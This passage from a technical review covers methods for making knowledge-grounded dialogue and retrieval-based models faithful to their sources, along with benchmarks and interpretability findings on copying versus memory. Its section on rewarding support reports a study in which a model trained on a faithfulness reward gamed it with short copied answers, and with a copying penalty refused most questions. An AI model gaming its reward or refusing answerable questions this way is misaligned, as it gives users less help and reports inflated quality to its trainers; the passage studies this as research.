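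Plain task arithmetic subtracts the same multiple of $\tau$ everywhere. Daheim and colleagues reasoned that some weights contribute more to hallucination than others, and estimated each weight's importance with Fisher information. For a set $D$ of replies $y$ with inputs $x$, they used the approximation

$$f = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y) \in D} \big(\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big)^2 ,$$

with one value per weight. The value is large if a small change to the weight would shift the model's predictions a lot. With $f_0$ computed on the ordinary dialogue data and $f_1$ on the hallucinated replies, the new weights are

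$$\theta' = \frac{\lambda_0 f_0\,\theta_0 - \lambda_1 f_1\,\tau}{\lambda_0 f_0 + \lambda_1 f_1},$$

where the constants $\lambda_0$ and $\lambda_1$ set the overall strength and every operation applies weight by weight. Writing $r$ for $\lambda_1 f_1 / (\lambda_0 f_0 + \lambda_1 f_1)$ turns this into $\theta' = (1-r)\,\theta_0 - r\,\tau$.

A weight of 0.50 that rises to 0.60 in the anti-expert has $\tau = 0.10$. If the weight matters 99 times as much for ordinary replies as for hallucinated ones, then $r = 0.01$ and its new value is 0.494, almost the same as before. If it matters equally for both, then $r = 0.5$ and its new value is 0.20. The method is called "removal" because, besides subtracting the change, the formula shrinks the weights that matter most for hallucination.

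Copying increased even though no part of this procedure directly targets overlap with the source. When Daheim and colleagues applied it to the smaller of their two Flan-T5 models, average density rose from 12.4 to 13.5 on Wizard of Wikipedia. On DSTC9, a customer-service dataset whose sources are short answers to frequent questions, it rose from 1.73 to 3.22. A likely reason is that the human replies with unsupported content are also the chatty ones in the speaker's own words. Subtracting what a model learned from them would then also remove some of its tendency to reword the source.

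The paper also adapts Quark, an earlier method for unlearning unwanted behaviour. After each round of training, the model writes replies, a program scores and labels them, and the model trains on the labelled replies. When generating a reply after training, the system gives the model the best label. Daheim and colleagues used the overlap and entailment labels from the control-token method, so their version of Quark in effect repeats that method on the model's own output.

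Three graduate students judged 218 Wizard of Wikipedia replies per model. They marked a reply as attributable only if the source supported all of it. They also rated cooperativeness from 1 to 3, giving 1 for substantial copying and 2 for real paraphrasing.

| Model | Attributable | Cooperativeness (1–3) | Paraphrasing (1–2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 | 72.3% | 1.74 | 1.19 |
| Control tokens | 85.5% | 1.58 | 1.12 |
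| Quark | 93.1% | 1.51 | 1.05 |
| Control tokens and Elastic Weight Removal | 96.8% | 1.50 | 1.08 |
| Elastic Weight Removal with a paraphrasing expert | 75.1% | 1.62 | 1.25 |

A paraphrasing score of 1.19 means that 19% of replies reworded the source. With control tokens and Elastic Weight Removal together, nearly every reply was attributable to the source, and only 8% were paraphrases. Control tokens account for much of this change, and the evaluation does not report results for Elastic Weight Removal on its own.

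On DSTC9, the same combination raised the share of attributable replies from 89.7% to 98.0%, but cooperativeness fell from 2.83 to 2.50 and paraphrasing from 1.71 to 1.36. Quark did not improve attribution on this dataset (86.0%), and cooperativeness (2.89) and paraphrasing (1.66) changed little.

To counter the copying, Daheim and colleagues trained another model on replies with low density but high coverage, which are probably faithful paraphrases. The formula adds this "expert" model's weight changes, scaled by $\lambda_2$. Raising $\lambda_2$ makes the final model reword more but lowers its faithfulness, so a developer can choose the balance between the two.

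At the setting the students judged, 25% of replies paraphrased the source, but 75.1% were attributable, only slightly more than plain Flan-T5's 72.3%. The difference is about six replies out of 218 and could be chance. Cooperativeness still fell, to 1.62. On DSTC9, the expert failed to preserve paraphrasing, which dropped to 1.49. Daheim and colleagues suspect their selection rule is the cause, because human replies in DSTC9 often end with a follow-up question, and the extra words lower a reply's density even if the rest is copied.

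### Rewriting the training replies

All of these methods take their examples of faithful replies from data where faithful replies often copy the source. FaithDial changed the examples by having editors revise 5,649 Wizard of Wikipedia conversations. They rewrote 84.7% of the wizard's replies, including generic and uncooperative ones. Editors were not allowed to copy the source, and automatic checks enforced this rule. When the source held no answer, they had to say so and offer something else from it. In the edited data, the wizard who mentioned a hidden cove became a bot that said, "An alternative to ocean waves could be lakes and rivers".

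Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues also added contrastive training, in which a model learns to tell a faithful reply from several unfaithful ones. They altered the source by swapping verbs or names, and let a model trained on the original data write replies to the altered version. They also used human replies labelled as hallucinated. The model represents the context (the conversation and source) and each reply as lists of numbers. Let $s_0$ be the dot product of the context's list with the faithful reply's, which is larger the better the two match, and let $s_1, \dots, s_k$ be the same for the unfaithful replies. The additional loss is

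$$L_{\text{contrast}} = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{i=1}^{k} e^{\,s_i - s_0}\Big).$$

The loss falls as the faithful reply's representation gets closer to the context's representation, relative to those of the unfaithful replies. A reply based on an altered source can share nearly all its words with the real source and still be wrong, so word overlap is a poor guide to faithfulness. This may be why the method did not encourage copying.

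Human judges rated 200 replies from each model on the same test conversations. They scored only the faithful replies for cooperativeness and paraphrasing, from 1 to 4.

| Training replies | Method | Unsupported | Cooperativeness | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia | T5 | 55.8% | 2.97 | 1.95 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | T5 with control tokens | 44.2% | 1.97 | 0.92 |
| FaithDial | T5 | 23.2% | 3.63 | 2.43 |
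| FaithDial | T5 with control tokens | 20.8% | 2.55 | 1.42 |
| FaithDial | T5 with contrastive training | 19.9% | 3.79 | 2.92 |

(The 0.92 is below the bottom of the stated scale, so that figure is doubtful.)

Plain T5 improved on all three measures when trained on FaithDial's replies. A model can therefore be faithful to its source and still paraphrase it, provided the training data contains enough replies that do both. Contrastive training had little unsupported content left to remove, and its advantage over plain T5 was about seven replies in 200. Its gain in paraphrasing was clearer. Control tokens, applied to the same clean data, again sharply lowered cooperativeness and paraphrasing, and raised faithfulness by only 2.4 points.

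The benefits of training on FaithDial carried over only partly to other kinds of conversation. On Topical-Chat, human judges found unsupported content in 41.0% of replies from a T5 trained on FaithDial, compared with 71.4% for a T5 trained on Topical-Chat itself. The FaithDial-trained model paraphrased far more (3.44 against 2.01) but was less cooperative (3.07 against 3.53).

### Models that neglect the conversation

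That loss of cooperativeness on Topical-Chat fits a later objection to FaithDial. Ghaddar, Alfonso-Hermelo and colleagues (2024), in *CHARP*, argued that the dataset teaches models to reword the source and ignore the conversation. They first fine-tuned GODEL, a dialogue model, on FaithDial, then removed parts of the conversation from its input. With only the last turn left, its replies resembled the human ones almost as much as before. BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences, fell from 15.5 to 14.3. With no conversation at all, BLEU fell to 13.1, and the automatic detector from the FaithDial paper found no unsupported replies.

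This is suggestive at best, because most FaithDial replies may not need the earlier turns. Ghaddar and colleagues therefore edited FaithDial examples to make the conversation matter. Each source now contains a relevant fact and a distracting one. In the hard version, the user might name a favourite colour and later ask which fruit is that colour. In the easy version, the user asks directly which fruit is typically red. Each version has 1,080 examples, and human annotators judged the replies.

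| Model | Correct, easy | Correct, hard | Restates the whole source, hard | Gives only the irrelevant fact, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, fine-tuned on FaithDial | 23% | 10% | 49% | 20% |
| GODEL, fine-tuned on FaithDial | 21% | 13% | 36% | 31% |
| Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned on FaithDial | 36% | 27% | 35% | 19% |
| Llama 2 7B, three examples in the prompt | 26% | 13% | 9% | 0% |
| Mixtral, three examples in the prompt | 71% | 64% | 7% | 2% |

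The fine-tuned models hardly ever added unsupported content. They mostly restated everything in the source, relevant or not. The ban on copying didn't prevent this, because it allows a close paraphrase of the entire source, which can be just as unresponsive to the user as a copy.

Ghaddar and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on FaithDial makes models lose the ability to take the conversation into account. The results for Llama 2 support only part of that conclusion. Fine-tuning did make the model restate the source, which the prompted version mostly didn't do. But it also doubled the share of correct replies on the hard version, because the prompted version often added unsupported content. The fine-tuned models also failed most of the easy examples, which require only the last question, so ignoring earlier turns can't be the whole problem. FaithDial's sources are usually a single sentence,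 so a model can do well by using all of it and gets little practice in leaving facts out. Any dataset with such short sources might have the same effect, and the comparison did not include a model fine-tuned on the original Wizard of Wikipedia replies.

Mixtral, a larger model not fine-tuned on FaithDial for this test, did far better with only three examples. The small fine-tuned models' neglect of the conversation is therefore less of a concern for assistants that work from a prompt, although Mixtral also did worse on the hard version.

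### Planning and decoding

Chawla and colleagues left the training replies as they were and trained T5 to write a list of keywords before each reply, hoping that this plan would help the reply stay faithful to the source and fit the conversation. Human raters scored the replies 0.770 for fit with the conversation and judged 87.3% of them attributable to the source, practically the same as for plain T5. They also trained an editor to improve the plans according to automatic scores. Those scores rose, but human ratings mostly did not, and the edited plans tended to produce shorter, blander replies.

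In *A Cause-Effect Look at Alleviating Hallucination of Knowledge-grounded Dialogue Generation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) changed the decoding step. Their system predicts each word twice, once from the source and the full conversation, and once from the source and the last question only. It subtracts a fraction of the second prediction from the first, which favours words that depend on the earlier conversation. That fraction shrinks to 30% of its previous value with every word, so the correction mainly affects the start of a reply. Yu and colleagues report less hallucination in tests on Chinese conversations.

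In *Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models*, Yang, Si and Lin (2025) found that instruction-tuned chat models also tend to copy a source placed in their prompt. To reduce copying, their system combines predictions made with and without the source. It gives the prediction with the source more weight when the two disagree strongly, or when the model is more confident with the source than without it. When the two agree, the model's own phrasing has more influence. A further step favours words close in meaning to the source.

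Compared with greedy decoding, this raised Llama 2's score for varied wording on FaithDial conversations from 31.4 to 35.6, and its faithfulness score from an automatic judge from 86.9 to 90.8. Nucleus sampling achieved the same variety, but its faithfulness score was only 79.7. These are automatic scores for a 2023 model, so they show that the approach can work, but not how well it works on newer models.

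### Rewarding support and rewording together

Developers now often train models by reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a question, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The score, or reward, sometimes includes faithfulness. For example, *Beyond Correctness* (2025) describes a reward for search assistants that combines accuracy with faithful reasoning but does not favour rewording the source.

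Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, explain what happens when the reward is simply the share of an answer's sentences that an automatic checker finds supported. Let $\rho$ be the share of sentences that the model copied, $s_c$ the proportion of copied sentences that pass, and $s_a$ the proportion of the model's own sentences that pass. Then the reward is

$$R = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a).$$

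In one set of human-labeled answers, 1.9% of copied sentences and 12.2% of self-written ones were unsupported. If the reward is the share of supported sentences, an answer with no copying would score 0.878 on average at these rates, and a fully copied one 0.981. A model can therefore raise its reward by copying more, without making its own sentences more reliable.

Pham and colleagues observed exactly this when they trained Qwen3.5-9B, a model with downloadable weights, to write paragraph-length answers from retrieved passages.

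| Training | Supported sentences | Words copied | Answer length in words | Refusals | Match with correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Faithfulness reward | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| With a penalty for drifting from the original model | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| With a penalty for copying | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 64.5% | 20.2% |

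With the plain reward, the model gave short, copied answers that were correct less often. Adding a penalty for copying stopped the copying, but the model then declined to answer most questions. Older dialogue models gave the same kinds of uncooperative and generic replies, but because of labels on human replies rather than a reward.

Their remedy, Authored-Sentence Credit, scores each sentence separately. For a sentence $y_s$ written in answer to question $q$ from passages $P$, the credit is

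$$r_s = \mathbf{1}[\text{copied share of } y_s < \tau_c]\;\cdot\;\mathbf{1}[g(y_s, q) < \kappa]\;\cdot\;\phi\big(g(y_s, P)\big).$$

Here $g$ is the checker's estimate of how likely it is that a text supports the sentence, and $\tau_c$ and $\kappa$ are thresholds. The first factor is zero for a copied sentence. The second is zero for an empty sentence, meaning one that the question alone supports, such as "The song was released" in answer to a question about a song. The last factor, $\phi$, is zero up to $\kappa$ and rises to 1 as the checker's estimate that the passages support the sentence approaches certainty.

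Training then compares each sentence's credit with the average across all sentences in the sampled answers. Sentences with above-average credit become more likely, and copied, empty or unsupported sentences become less likely whenever any other sentence receives credit. Ordinary reinforcement learning of this type scores whole answers, so a copied sentence can be reinforced because the rest of the answer is good.

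Pham and colleagues trained four models this way and tested them on five collections of questions. At the median, the error rate of self-written sentences fell by 38%, and answers contained 46% more supported sentences in the model's own words. None of the models copied more, wrote shorter answers or refused more often. Two language models acting as judges rated the answers about as good as those of the untrained models and better than those from every other training method.

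It is unknown whether it would do the same for dialogue. The tests used single questions with long answers, where a reader may not mind an extra fact or two. The credit also doesn't depend on whether a sentence answers the question, so a supported and reworded sentence about the wrong fact, like the irrelevant replies that Ghaddar and colleagues found, could still earn full credit.

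## How current language models choose between the source and memory

Training can make a model more likely to copy the source, but it doesn't erase the information stored in the model's weights, so the model can draw on either at each word. In the HalluLens example, a document places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars, and a model would answer "Mars" if it copied the document or "Paris" if it relied on memory. Researchers can now partly trace both processes inside a model.

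### Copying heads and feed-forward layers

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token of its input as a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. The attention heads and feed-forward network in each layer add their outputs to each list. After the last layer, the model converts the result into a score, called a logit, for every token it could write next, then converts the logits into probabilities.

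An attention head compares the current position in the text with earlier ones, gives each a weight, and adds a weighted mixture of their information to the current position. In a copying head, attending to a token mainly raises that token's logit.

Induction heads make a model that has copied a word or two from its source more likely to copy the next one. Suppose the source is the invented surfing sentence and the model has just written "a few rivers". An induction head finds "rivers" in the source and raises the logit of the word that follows it there, "also".

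A feed-forward network works on one position at a time and can't look at other words. It can use what the attention heads have already collected there, but anything further has to come from its weights. Researchers often describe it as a memory of keys and values. When the running total matches a pattern from training, such as a question about the 2024 Olympics, the network adds an associated continuation, such as "Paris". (The division is not strict, because feed-forward networks also help with grammar and much else.)

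### Evidence that recall can outweigh copying

Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, looked for these two routes in Llama 2 7B, a chat model from 2023. They used RAGTruth, a collection of model answers written from supplied text, in which people marked the unsupported parts. They focused on cases where the source was correct and relevant, so a bad search could not have caused the unsupported content.

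They measured use of the source separately for each attention head. For every token the model wrote, they took the 10% of source tokens to which the head had given the most weight, and averaged the model's final-layer representations of those tokens into a single list $e$. With $x$ the final-layer representation at the token being written, the score is the cosine similarity

$$E = \frac{e \cdot x}{\|e\|\,\|x\|}.$$

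It is high when the model writes something close in meaning to what the head attended to.

For recall, they converted the running total into next-token probabilities twice in each layer, just before the feed-forward network adds its output ($q_{\text{before}}$) and just after ($q_{\text{after}}$). The score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two,

$$P = \tfrac12 \mathrm{KL}(q_{\text{before}} \,\|\, m) + \tfrac12 \mathrm{KL}(q_{\text{after}} \,\|\, m), \qquad m = \tfrac12 (q_{\text{before}} + q_{\text{after}}),$$

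where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. If a network changes "Mars" from 0.8 to 0.3 and "Paris" from 0.2 to 0.7, then $P$ is about 0.13. It would be 0 if the network changed nothing, and it can't exceed 0.69.

Of the model's 1,024 attention heads, 1,006 had higher source scores on the faithful answers than on the hallucinated ones. The heads with the largest differences tended to be copying heads, with a correlation of 0.41. In the later layers, the feed-forward networks had higher recall scores on the hallucinated answers. Sun and colleagues found that attention heads seldom missed the relevant passage, and that more often the model attended to it but lost the information before writing the word.

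These are correlations, and the source score is limited as evidence of a cause because a faithful answer resembles its source. Its representations will probably be similar to the source's however the model produced it. The recall score also counts any change a feed-forward network makes, including a harmless choice between synonyms. Sun and colleagues accept that the scores are rough proxies.

Their intervention is better evidence. They added noise to the attention of the copying heads and, separately, amplified the feed-forward networks whose recall scores correlated with hallucination. Both changes reduced the probability of the faithful answers significantly more than the same changes to other heads and networks did. So these parts of the model affect whether it can produce a faithful answer, but they may not cause most of the hallucinations that occur without interference.

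How well the two scores predict hallucination gives some idea of how much they explain. Sun and colleagues combined them into

$$H(t) = \alpha \sum_{l \in F} P_t^{\,l} \;-\; \beta \sum_{(l,h) \in A} E_t^{\,l,h},$$

where $t$ is a token, $F$ the set of selected feed-forward networks and $A$ the set of copying heads. The positive constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ come from a regression. Given one hallucinated and one faithful answer from Llama 2 7B, the better version of this detector gives the hallucinated one the higher score about 75% of the time on RAGTruth, against 50% for guessing and 73% for the best earlier method in the comparison. The balance of copying and recall is evidently part of the story, but it leaves a lot unexplained.

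### Raising the weight of the source during decoding

The same scores can steer a model as it writes. Sun and colleagues call their method Add Attention Reduce FFN (AARF). It computes $H(t)$ for each token and does nothing unless the score is above a threshold. If it is, AARF recalculates the logits as

$$z = \Big(x_0 + \sum_{l,h} a_{l,h}\,\mathrm{Attn}^{l,h} + \sum_{l} b_l\,\mathrm{FFN}^{l}\Big) W_U .$$

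Here $x_0$ is the list the current position started with, $\mathrm{Attn}^{l,h}$ and $\mathrm{FFN}^l$ are what the attention heads and feed-forward networks add, and $W_U$ is the matrix that turns the total into logits. The multiplier $a_{l,h}$ is a constant above 1 for copying heads, and $b_l$ is a constant between 0 and 1 for the selected feed-forward networks. All other multipliers are 1, which leaves those contributions unchanged.

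As an invented example, suppose only two tokens are possible, "Mars" and "Paris". The copying heads add 2.0 to the logit of "Mars", and the selected networks add 2.5 to that of "Paris", which gives "Mars" a probability of 38%. Multiplying these contributions by 1.2 and 0.7 respectively changes the logits to 2.4 and 1.75 and raises the probability of "Mars" to 66%.

Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o compare answers that three Llama models wrote with and without AARF, and it more often judged the AARF answers truthful. They claim only that AARF reduces hallucination to a certain extent. AARF needs access to the model's internals, so a company that uses a model through a commercial interface can't apply it. Yang and colleagues' method, described earlier, needs less access because it works on the probabilities the model produces with and without the source.

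### When the source contradicts memory

Copying from the source and recalling from memory usually lead to the same answer, so researchers test which one a model relies on by giving it false sources. FaithEval, which Yifei Ming and colleagues published in 2025, includes 1,000 multiple-choice science questions, each with a passage that supports a wrong answer. The test counts that answer as correct, so a model that ignores the passage and answers from accurate memory scores zero.

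*Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (Long, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists the scores of 18 models, all from 2024 or earlier. GPT-4 Turbo scored lowest, at 41.2%. Larger models often followed the passage less than smaller ones from the same family.

| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8B, 70B) | 66.5% | 60.5% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B, 70B) | 68.5% | 55.2% |
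| Phi-3 (mini, medium) | 75.7% | 60.8% |
| GPT-4o (mini, full) | 50.9% | 47.5% |
| Gemma 2 (9B, 27B) | 55.7% | 55.7% |
| Command R (R, R+) | 69.3% | 73.6% |

Long and colleagues suggest that larger models rely more on memory. A simpler explanation is that larger models know more science. A small model that never learned a fact has no memory of it to conflict with the passage. The pattern also has exceptions. The gaps for GPT-4o and Command R are about as large as chance could produce with 1,000 questions, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model by the standards of 2024, scored 73.9%.

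A low score is also not clearly a fault. A useful assistant would probably report what the passage claims and add that it is wrong, but a multiple-choice test doesn't allow that. FaithEval measures whether a model follows its source regardless of whether the source is correct. Developers want this when the source is a company's new price list and the model remembers the old one, but it is less clearly desirable when the source is a web page full of errors.

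A second test, ConFiQA, varies how much the passage conflicts with the model's memory. Some questions need only one fact, which the passage gives wrongly. Others need several steps of reasoning, and the passage alters either one of the facts or all of them. Long and colleagues told Llama 3.1 8B to answer strictly from the passage. It gave the passage's answer to 49.9% of the single-fact questions and 15.5% of the multi-step questions with every fact altered. With the original, true passages, the model without further training answered 90.0% of those multi-step questions correctly. Some of the drop may reflect caution rather than recall, since Long and colleagues had added "unknown" as an option.

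### The case for copying

Long and colleagues argue that copying is the right goal in fields like medicine, though so far it has mostly appeared as an unwanted side effect of training. They reason that each paraphrase gives a model another chance to add something from memory, and that a reader can verify a quoted sentence by finding it in the source.

Their starting point was a pattern in RAGTruth, where six models had answered the same 839 questions. The models with higher coverage and density had less unsupported content. They then wrote three prompts to produce answers that copy heavily. The first has a model pick out relevant sentences and put them in order. The second adds linking sentences of up to 15 words. In the third, one copy of the model writes an answer and another reviews it, for up to five rounds, until the answer reaches a copying score of 0.99. With coverage $\kappa$ and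 density $\delta$, this score is

$$\sigma = 0.6\,\kappa + \min\!\big(\delta^{0.25}/4,\; 0.4\big).$$

To reach 0.99, an answer must have a coverage of at least 0.983 and a density of about 6 or more. Almost all of its words must therefore come from the source, although the writer can choose which passages to use and how to join them.

To train a model, Long and colleagues took 365 questions with their sources and generated six answers to each, three with the copying prompts and three with ordinary ones. They filtered these for faithfulness, copying, relevance and fluency, and had a language model rank the rest. Where a question had a known answer, they attached it to the best copying answer and attached wrong answers to the other copying ones. This gave roughly five pairs per question, each with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. They then used direct preference optimization,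 which minimizes

$$L = -\log \operatorname{sigmoid}\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

Here $x$ is the question with its source, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model, and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one, compared with the original model.

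The result, CopyPasteLLM, did very well on FaithEval. The table gives accuracy for versions of Llama 3 8B on questions with false sources.

| Method | Training questions | FaithEval | ConFiQA, one fact | ConFiQA, all steps altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0 | 67.1% | 51.5% | 37.3% |
| ParamMute | 32,580 | 68.5% | 74.4% | 81.4% |
| Canoe | 10,000 | 71.4% | 64.3% | 64.5% |
| Context-DPO | 18,000 | 80.2% | 88.9% | 92.1% |
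| CopyPasteLLM | 365 | 92.8% | 83.6% | 86.8% |

CopyPasteLLM's lead over Context-DPO on FaithEval, 92.8% against 80.2%, is less impressive than it looks, because 241 of its 365 training questions came from FaithEval. Long and colleagues tested it on the other 759, but these were the same kind of question. Context-DPO was trained on ConFiQA and scored higher there. The fairer comparison is with ParamMute and Canoe on ConFiQA, since none of these three methods was trained on it. CopyPasteLLM scored higher than both with far fewer training examples, so the approach does carry over to new material.

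ParamMute is also relevant to Sun and colleagues' account, because it suppresses the feed-forward networks most involved in recall. Compared with a prompt alone, it more than doubled accuracy on the hardest ConFiQA questions but gained only 1.4 points on FaithEval. It also includes fine-tuning, so weaker recall alone does not explain even the large gain.

### How much of the gain comes from copying

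The link between more copying and less hallucination in RAGTruth can't show that copying prevents hallucination. The six models differ in size, training and much else, and a better model might copy more and hallucinate less for unrelated reasons. Part of the link also follows almost automatically from how RAGTruth measures hallucination. Annotators mark unsupported words, and they will seldom mark a word inside a long quotation from the source, so an answer that is nearly all quotation has few words left to mark.

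The experiment with prompts is a better test because it changes how much a given model copies, but its results depend on how the answers are judged. Long and colleagues compared the prompts using two automatic scores, AlignScore and MiniCheck, which they also used to filter the training answers. Both are consistency scores, so they may favour copied wording for its own sake. For Llama 3.1 8B, the prompt with linking sentences raised the average of the two scores from 70.7 to 82.0. But a language model that compared answers in pairs for distorted facts and false connections rated the ordinary prompt higher, at 1536 against 1387. By the usual formula for such ratings, the ordinary prompt would win about 70% of comparisons. The same reversal occurred with two of the other three models. A linking phrase such as "As a result" can turn two accurate quotations into a claim that isn't in the source.

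The other two copying prompts did better than the ordinary prompt on both kinds of judgment for all four models. So copying can help, as long as the model doesn't distort the meaning when it joins the copied pieces.

For the trained model, the attached answers matter as much as the copying. FaithEval counts the passage's false answer as correct, so attaching that answer to the preferred response trains a model to side with the source. When Long and colleagues left out the attached answers, accuracy on ConFiQA often fell almost to the level of the untrained model. When they left out the copying responses instead, accuracy fell less.

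CopyPasteLLM helps most when the source is false. On the ConFiQA questions with every step altered, it raised Llama 3.1 8B from 15.5% to 83.5%. With true passages for the same type of question, the model rose from 90.0% to 94.9%. Across three models and four sets of questions with true sources, average accuracy rose from 90.3% to 95.7%. Much of that gain came from an older model, Mistral 7B, which rose from 71.2% to 91.9% on one set.

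Copying helps less if the source doesn't settle the question. The PubMedQA dataset contains questions about the findings of medical papers and records whether annotators agreed on each answer at once or had to negotiate. Where they agreed at once, CopyPasteLLM raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 75.5% to 86.9%. On the negotiated questions, accuracy rose only from 48.9% to 51.3%, and for Llama 3.1 8B it fell slightly. Long and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the source contains the answer. That assumption often fails in ordinary conversation, and multiple-choice accuracy doesn't measure whether a person would find the copied reply useful.

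Long and colleagues also looked for what had changed inside the model. Their probe runs each question twice, once with the source and once without. It examines the most likely next tokens at every step of the answer written with the source. It attributes a token to the source if the token appears there, and to memory if the token appears in the answer written without the source. It ignores tokens that appear in both, and function words like "the".

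CopyPasteLLM gave more weight to tokens from the source than the original model did, and gave it earlier in the answer. It also gave less weight to tokens from memory. Plots of the model's internal representations showed little change for source tokens and a large change for memory tokens. Long and colleagues infer that training reduced competition from memory rather than improving how the model processes the source. This fits what Sun and colleagues found about feed-forward networks. But the probe identifies the source by its wording, so any model that copies more will appear to rely on the source more. If a faithful paraphrase uses "a handful of rivers", the probe won't count "handful" as coming from the source, and will count it as memory if the answer without the source also used that word.

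### Error rates when models receive a text

FaithEval's false passages are an extreme case. For ordinary texts, the company Vectara keeps a public leaderboard of hallucination rates. It relaunched the leaderboard in late 2025 with more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens. Each model must summarize an article using only the information in it, and the prompt adds "Do not infer" and forbids internal knowledge. Vectara's own detection model, HHEM, scores each summary from 0 to 1, and anything below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. Refusals don't count, but the leaderboard reports how often each model answered.

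At the relaunch, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, then Google's newest and strongest model, had a rate of 13.6%. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. So the more capable models were not more faithful to the source. This may be because they draw more inferences, which the prompt forbids even when they are sound. Rates were higher for long and technical articles.

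These rates depend on the detector's accuracy. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) examines the limitations of such detectors, including HHEM, and proposes an alternative called FaithJudge. FaithJudge shows a language model examples of hallucinations that people have marked in other answers based on the same article, then asks it to judge a new answer. It agreed with human judgments notably more often than existing automatic methods, which implies that a leaderboard using one of those methods misclassifies a fair number of summaries.

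### Error rates over several turns

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests models in three-turn conversations without supplying a text, whereas Vectara's test supplies a text but involves no conversation. Its 950 opening questions cover law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, and a language model writes the user's follow-up questions. The model under test must cite a source for its factual claims, either from memory or with a web search. In the first three fields, a claim counts as a hallucination if the cited work doesn't exist, is misdescribed or doesn't support the claim. In programming, a whole response counts as hallucinated if it uses a package, function or argument that doesn't exist.

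| Field | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | GPT-5.2 (thinking) | GPT-5.2 (thinking) with web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medicine | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

These were among the strongest public models at the start of 2026, and newer ones have since replaced them. Fan and colleagues deliberately chose hard questions, so the rates are a poor guide to everyday use.

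HalluHard's rates are also not comparable with Vectara's, because HalluHard mostly counts single claims and Vectara counts whole summaries. If a summary makes ten claims, each with the same independent chance of being wrong, a 13.6% rate of faulty summaries corresponds to about 1.5% of claims. Under the same assumption, if 30% of claims are wrong, only about 17% of answers with five claims will be free of errors.

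Web search mostly cured the invented references. On the research questions, it cut the share of claims with a faulty reference from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude Opus 4.5, and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2. The share of claims that the cited work didn't support also fell, from 83.9% to 29.5% and from 73.8% to 51.6%, but it remained at least four times as high as the share with a faulty reference. Fan and colleagues point out that many papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models couldn't open from the links they found. A model in that position has the title and perhaps a summary of the paper, and presumably takes the details from memory. This is a different failure from ignoring a text in the prompt, though the reader sees the same thing, a real reference attached to a claim it doesn't support. (The automatic judge agreed with people on 87.9% of such decisions, and two human annotators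 agreed with each other on 92.5%, so some of the reported errors are probably the judge's.)

Larger models did better here. The average rate without web search fell from 85.1% for GPT-5 nano to 75.9% for GPT-5 mini and 71.8% for GPT-5. On FaithEval, where the correct answer is the false one given in the passage, larger models often did worse. Both results make sense if larger models have more in memory, which helps when there is no source but interferes when the source contradicts it.

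In a separate test, Fan and colleagues asked models short questions about real but obscure artworks and papers, and about made-up ones. The models declined to answer more often when the item was made up, and gave wrong answers more often when it was real. Fan and colleagues suggest that a real but obscure item leaves some trace in the training data, enough for a model to guess but not to answer correctly.

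In the three fields that required citations, hallucination became more common in later turns. The model receives the whole conversation each time, including its own mistakes, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn reappeared later. Copying heads can copy from an earlier answer too, since nothing in the mechanism distinguishes it from the source. In programming, hallucination became less common in later turns, apparently because users' requests narrowed from building a whole program to fixing one function.

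Such conversations may be easier than real ones because a language model plays the user. *MTRAG* (2025), the predecessor of the MTRAG-UN benchmark described earlier, compares conversations that people created with synthetic ones. All models had higher faithfulness scores on the synthetic conversations by both automatic measures.

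## How factual consistency scores are computed

Programs computed many of the hallucination rates quoted so far. A factual consistency score estimates how far a source supports a reply. Programs calculate it from those two texts and sometimes the conversation too. Researchers validate such a score by comparing it with human annotators' judgments.

### The human yardstick

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives rules for judging whether a source supports a reply, and many later studies have adopted them. It calls a reply Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS) if a typical reader would accept the sentence "According to the source, X", where X is what the reply states.

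In their example, a user asks about George Harrison's first solo album, the system names *Wonderwall Music*, and the user asks how old he was when it came out. The reply "he was 25 years old" is incomplete by itself, so annotators have to read it as "George Harrison was 25 years old when *Wonderwall Music* came out." The source gives only his date of birth, in February 1943, and the album's release date, in November 1968. His age follows from the two dates, so the reply passes.

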